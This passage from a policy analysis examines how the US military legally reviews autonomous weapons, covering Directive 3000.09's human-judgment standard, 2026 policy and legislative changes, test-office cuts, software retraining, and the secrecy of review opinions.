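This view is partly right. It keeps a commander from blaming the software, and it avoids a rather strange debate about whether machines can obey treaties. But it leaves a practical difficulty, because the commander has to decide before the drone has found anything. If the drone searches for four hours, a civilian radar could switch on in the third hour, long after the commander last looked at the area. The commander's judgment at launch becomes less reliable as the search gets longer and the area gets larger.

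The directive's limits on time and area help with this problem and give the lawyer something concrete to check. A 20-minute search of a small area that the unit has just surveyed is much easier to defend than an open-ended search. Under the American approach, few autonomous weapons are likely to fail the third question outright, and most of the legal work concerns the conditions of use.

The United States also argues that autonomy can make attacks more lawful. In a March 2018 paper submitted to the UN talks and quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it claimed that automated functions can hit military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". That is plausible for some weapons, since a missile that recognizes its target in the last seconds of flight may well miss less often than one that only flies to a map coordinate. But a lawyer would still need test data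 showing that the claim holds for the weapon under review. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want to ban autonomous weapons, partly because they doubt that the weapons can comply with the rules on protecting civilians.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In the senior-level review, officials check before development that the design allows this. Before fielding, they check that the weapon, its training and its procedures have been shown to allow it. The standard concerns broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and those decisions can come before the weapon picks a target. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard does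 not require human control or human approval of each attack, although news reports often say it does.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither edition of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023), which has campaigned against autonomous weapons alongside the clinic, calls the 2023 edition "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns that these weapons raise. The worry is that, without a definition, officials could approve almost any weapon and describe the human role in it, however small, as appropriate.

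The United States replies that the standard is deliberately vague, and described it that way in a 2016 statement at the UN, according to Just Security. An August 2018 paper for the talks called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and argued that the right level of judgment can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

The ship-defense gun gives this reply some force. If a sailor had to approve each shot, a large salvo of missiles might sink the ship before the sailor finished. With the radar-hunting drone, there may be hours to ask a human, at least while the radio link works. A rule strict enough for the drone could make the gun useless, so a single rule that kept the gun usable would barely constrain the drone.

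But this argument applies only to a single fixed level of human involvement. The Department could still publish separate criteria for defensive guns, loitering munitions and other common types, or examples of weapons that failed review. The 2023 edition provides some criteria through its rules on time limits, areas, training and controls that operators can understand, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement that an outsider could use to show that a particular weapon falls short.

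### What changed in 2026

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that passed on September 3, 2026. No new edition appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still applies. NSPM-11 also orders yearly reviews, which CSIS notes put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The previous rewrite came after more than ten years.

The new edition's contents are hard to predict from the memorandum. The White House wants the military to remove "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, which could mean more exemptions or faster approvals. It also wants military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If applied strictly, that definition could set a tougher standard than the current one for a drone that has lost its radio link.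 The memorandum does not mention legal reviews of weapons or "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it neither protects those requirements nor requires the Pentagon to drop them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 in June to advance its defense bill for fiscal 2027, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited it by its bill number, S. 4784.

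Besides putting the review process into statute, the Senate bill would effectively bar using autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The bill would keep the disputed phrase but attach requirements to it. Liang writes that these include operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets.

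These requirements would answer part of the critics' objection, since an outsider could at least check whether a weapon can be stopped. They might also be difficult to meet, because one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons is to keep fighting when the enemy jams communications, and an operator cannot supervise a drone that is out of contact. The difficulty would depend largely on whether the final law required supervision throughout a mission or only while a link was available.

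The bill would also give the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation the added duty of ensuring that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. If Congress passed the testing duties and accepted the cut, the reviewing lawyers and senior officials could end up with less test data, despite having a stronger legal right to good data.

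## Are the reviews adequate for autonomous weapons, and can outsiders check them?

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether the current review processes and legal standards for autonomous weapons are sufficient. Most doubts are about how much a lawyer can know about such a weapon before anyone uses it, and what happens when its software changes afterwards. A separate complaint is that outsiders can't see the legal opinions, so they have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances about their quality.

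### Predicting what the weapon will do

An artillery shell has much the same effect wherever it lands, but the radar-hunting drone's effects depend on which radars are nearby and how its software reacts to them. The lawyer has to judge those effects before the drone is deployed. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write that a reviewer must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. AI makes this harder because its performance can be unreliable, and often nobody can explain how it got from an input to an output.

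A good test record doesn't fully solve the problem. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that without a technical explanation, a system's success in telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". If the drone attacked the right radar in 97 of 100 tests, but every military radar on the range stood on a truck, the software may have learned to look for trucks. Nobody would notice until the drone reached a country where civilian airports also keep radars on trucks. An enemy can also exploit such weaknesses. Buchan gives the example of an enemy changing a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

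According to Buchan, technical experts have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defense, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer can refuse approval.

This answer is good in principle because a lawyer who doesn't know enough can say no. It is weaker in the United States, where the reviewing attorney generally can't impose conditions alone and no published rule defines how many errors are too many. Commanders' legal advisers can later consider the particular place and target, but Goussac and Liivoja note that opaque software makes the advisers' job harder too.

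### Tires on tanks

At a West Point symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tires on its tanks and the sensors on friendly autonomous weapons stop recognizing the tanks as military objectives. The software then needs an update. McKee and Colclough, who described the scenario for the Lieber Institute, write that such updates may have to happen within hours because the enemy will keep changing its disguises.

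The Army's rule requires a new legal opinion only if the update substantially changes the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. One could reasonably argue that it doesn't, because the Army approved the weapon for attacking tanks, the warhead is the same, and the update only restores what the weapon could do last week.

But the engineers have also trained the software to classify some large objects covered in tires as tanks, and nobody yet knows what else it will now misidentify. It might mistake a farm trailer stacked with old tires for a tank. The intended use would be unchanged, but the actual effects could be quite different. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to training data can change a model's behavior in significant ways that are hard to interpret. They add that testing a new version can take longer than developing the next one, so a unit that always used the latest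 software could always be using a version that hadn't been fully tested.

The testing rules are stricter here than the legal ones. The Congressional Research Service explains that Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after changes to a system's operating state, including those due to machine learning, to confirm that the system still works as intended and has kept its safety features. The Army might therefore be able to skip the new legal opinion but not the tests. Engineers could prepare by keeping a fixed set of test images, including trailers, tractors and buses, and running every new version on it. That might take an hour, but it would catch only the mistakes that somebody had thought to test for.

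Some governments and scholars favor reviewing AI weapons throughout their service life, as Australia's guide to legal reviews does for autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change. Modifying defensive cyber software to pursue attackers into their own networks would require one, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define more strictly when retraining on new enemy tactics calls for another review. A definition based on measured behavior would probably work better than one based on intentions. For example, a lawyer should review the weapon again if the new version attacks more civilian vehicles in tests than the old one did.

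A weapon that kept learning during a mission would be a much bigger problem, because it could change after its last test. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue that such a weapon almost certainly couldn't get the testing it would need before fielding. But they also object to including this kind of learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon, and many existing autonomous weapons don't learn at all. For weapons that do use machine learning, the more immediate problem is that engineers retrain the software between missions.

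### A smaller test office

Both the lawyer and the engineers need trustworthy tests, and the Pentagon has been shrinking the office that oversees them, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The military services run most of the tests, and the office provides an independent check. Its director has a representative on the working group that advises on senior-level reviews of autonomous weapons.

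In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, studied the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which is quoted in a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, and staff still had to cover subjects they didn't know well. The GAO saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

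The Pentagon had requested a two-thirds cut in the office's budget in April 2026, before the auditors reported. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million for the office in fiscal 2026 and requests $112.4 million for fiscal 2027. Congress had already passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the letter's signers say the audit shows that the Pentagon isn't complying. The cut was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was only a draft awaiting markup.

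A lawyer reviewing the drone gets much of the evidence from the organization that wants to buy it, so a second opinion from an office with no stake in the purchase is valuable. Former officials told Defense One that the reorganization might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services can still test their own weapons, and GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes.

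Many fast-moving projects were never under the office's oversight. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a quicker route for prototypes and rapid fielding, according to the Warren letter. Autonomous drones could plausibly take that route. No public evidence connects the staff cuts to a faulty legal opinion, but such evidence would be hard to find because the opinions are secret.

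### When software chooses the target

CSIS argues that officials still apply Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, not to the software that commands it. Suppose one program analyzes sensor data and picks a radar to attack, and a simple drone then flies to the coordinates it receives. If only the drone counts as the weapon, the weapon doesn't look autonomous, and the program that chose the target is outside the directive.

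Legal reviews have a gap similar to the one CSIS sees in the directive. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan would count as means any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. On that view, Israel's Lavender system, which marks people as suspected militants, needs a review even though humans make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so similar American software would need a review only if it were an integral part of a weapon. Buchan thinks Israel's Iron Dome air defense system meets that condition as a whole, because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it.

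The American exemption for software that only advises a commander makes sense only when a human really makes the decision. Once software both picks the radar and sends the drone, the directive's definition and Buchan's test both seem to cover it. The Pentagon could therefore close much of the gap by changing how it applies the directive's existing wording.

Targeting software with a nominal human check would remain a difficult case. Goussac and Liivoja favor asking what a system does and whether any rule of international law governs that function, rather than whether it is technically a weapon. This approach would probably require reviews of software that nominates targets but not of most navigation and maintenance tools, which should keep the extra work manageable.

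### Moving the lawyers closer

McKee and Colclough call the Army's centralized review a "single point of failure" that can't keep up with changes at the front. They propose three options. A unit's own legal adviser could write the preliminary opinion, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. Theater commands could take over some categories of review, or headquarters could review a basic system and leave later modifications to lawyers in the theater. Headquarters could also have a fast-track board, with AI helping to sort the requests.

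Michael Meier also supports delegation. In the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025), he writes that the existing process has worked very well since 1974, but that units buying and modifying cheap drones could bring weapons to the battlefield with no review. That risk is a strong argument for delegation, because a quick review by a brigade lawyer is better than none. Meier would have the headquarters reviewers help local lawyers keep their opinions consistent.

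The brigade lawyer may find it hard to be independent, though, because he or she advises the commander who wants the weapon, perhaps while soldiers are dying for lack of it. Final approval from headquarters would provide some independence, but it could come after the weapon had been used in combat. Buchan also doubts that legal advisers on the battlefield will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who do.

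Wood and Hamilton would instead put legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, to give advice when the company wants it. Review would then run alongside development, and an adviser could spot a problem before engineers built several more versions on top of it. The advisers might also gain access to useful evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note that companies may hold extensive performance data that contracts and proprietary claims can keep from governments.

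The adviser wouldn't have to please a commander, but independence could suffer in other ways. The company would decide when to ask for advice, and might not ask after an embarrassing test result. A later reviewer might also be reluctant to reject a design that a government colleague had helped to shape. The plan should leave the formal decision with a lawyer who had no part in the design. It would be much less attractive if the adviser's approval began to replace that decision.

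In the tires-on-tanks case, the theater lawyer is close to the commander but probably far from the test data, while the embedded adviser may sit next to the engineers retraining the software. The two proposals could be combined. Headquarters could approve the basic weapon and specify in advance that a theater lawyer may approve retraining it to recognize new disguises, provided the new version passes a fixed test on civilian vehicles. The adviser would help the lawyer get the results quickly. The people under the most time pressure would then not have to decide which mistakes are acceptable, which is the most important judgment.

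### National reviews and a new treaty

Even a perfect review would not satisfy critics who think the law is inadequate. A reviewing lawyer can only apply existing rules, and in the US view none of them prohibits autonomy as such. A lawyer who disliked letting a machine choose which people to attack would still have to approve the weapon if it passed the ordinary tests.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic therefore want a treaty and matching national laws and policies. The treaty would ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2023 that more than 70 countries saw a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. The United States opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments.

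Goussac and Liivoja defend national reviews as a "potent safeguard" against weapons that can't comply with the law. But they don't claim that reviews can replace international rules, and they expect reviews to help countries carry out whatever rules they agree on. This narrows their disagreement with supporters of a treaty. If a treaty required meaningful human control, someone would still have to decide whether a particular drone had it, probably a government lawyer doing something very like a weapons review.

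Reviews are a poor substitute for a treaty partly because so few governments seem to conduct them. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to do so, although Article 36 binds more than 170. During the drafting of Additional Protocol I, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support. Each government still checks its own weapons, and other governments have no agreed way to verify the results.

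### Who can read the opinions?

A few American legal opinions on weapons are public. *The Army Lawyer*, the Army's legal journal, printed one on lasers as antipersonnel weapons in 1988 and another on combat shotguns in 1997. The shotgun opinion discusses Germany's 1918 protest against American shotguns, and readers can follow the argument and disagree with it. No legal opinion on a modern autonomous weapon appears to be public.

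The Pentagon is also reluctant to discuss the senior-level review. According to Human Rights Watch, when civil society groups asked about reviews under the 2012 directive at a January 2023 briefing, an official said that his colleagues were constantly discussing which weapons should have one, but he would not comment on individual weapons.

Buchan writes that governments usually keep legal reviews secret for national security reasons, and accepts that these reasons can be legitimate. A legal opinion on the radar-hunting drone might reveal which radars the drone confuses, and an enemy could use that information to protect its own radars. Legal privilege is another obstacle, since the opinion is a lawyer's confidential advice to a client. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold both classified information and privileged advice.

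These reasons justify withholding a lot, but probably not everything. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews each year, the number of rejections, or a summary of its reasoning with the technical details removed. Buchan writes that secrecy leads to uneven reviews and to doubts about whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. Goussac and Liivoja recommend openness about how reviews work even where the results must stay secret. The United States is fairly open about its process, because anyone can read the services' regulations and Directive 3000.09, but outsiders can't tell from the regulations how well the lawyers follow them.

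The test office used to publish unclassified annual reports on major weapons. These gave outsiders some idea of the evidence available to the lawyers, though they were not legal opinions. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. They were gone by July 31, 2026, according to the Warren letter, which asked Hegseth to restore them.

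### What Congress receives

Congress has given itself more access than the public has, through three annual defense acts.

| Provision | What the Pentagon must send to the defense committees | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | Notice of changes to Directive 3000.09, with a description and reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Annually through 2029 |
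| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notice of each waiver under the directive, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

Section 1061 also adds legal reviews to the annual reports. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, inserts a reference to "any legal review" in three places in the list of required contents. This should help Congress learn about the lawyers' work as well as the senior officials' decisions. However, the section does not clearly entitle Congress to the legal opinions themselves, and members could learn little about the quality of the reviews from a list of those completed.

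None of the annual reports appears to be public. The Pentagon must send the waiver notices to the committees in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary, but the law does not require it to publish them. The Pentagon also does not have to state in the notices whether a lawyer had finished reviewing the weapon when the Deputy Secretary granted the waiver.

The Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would add a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to Liang. Reviewing lawyers with access to it could compare what they had expected a weapon to do with what it did in the field. Even good test results alone don't allow that comparison.
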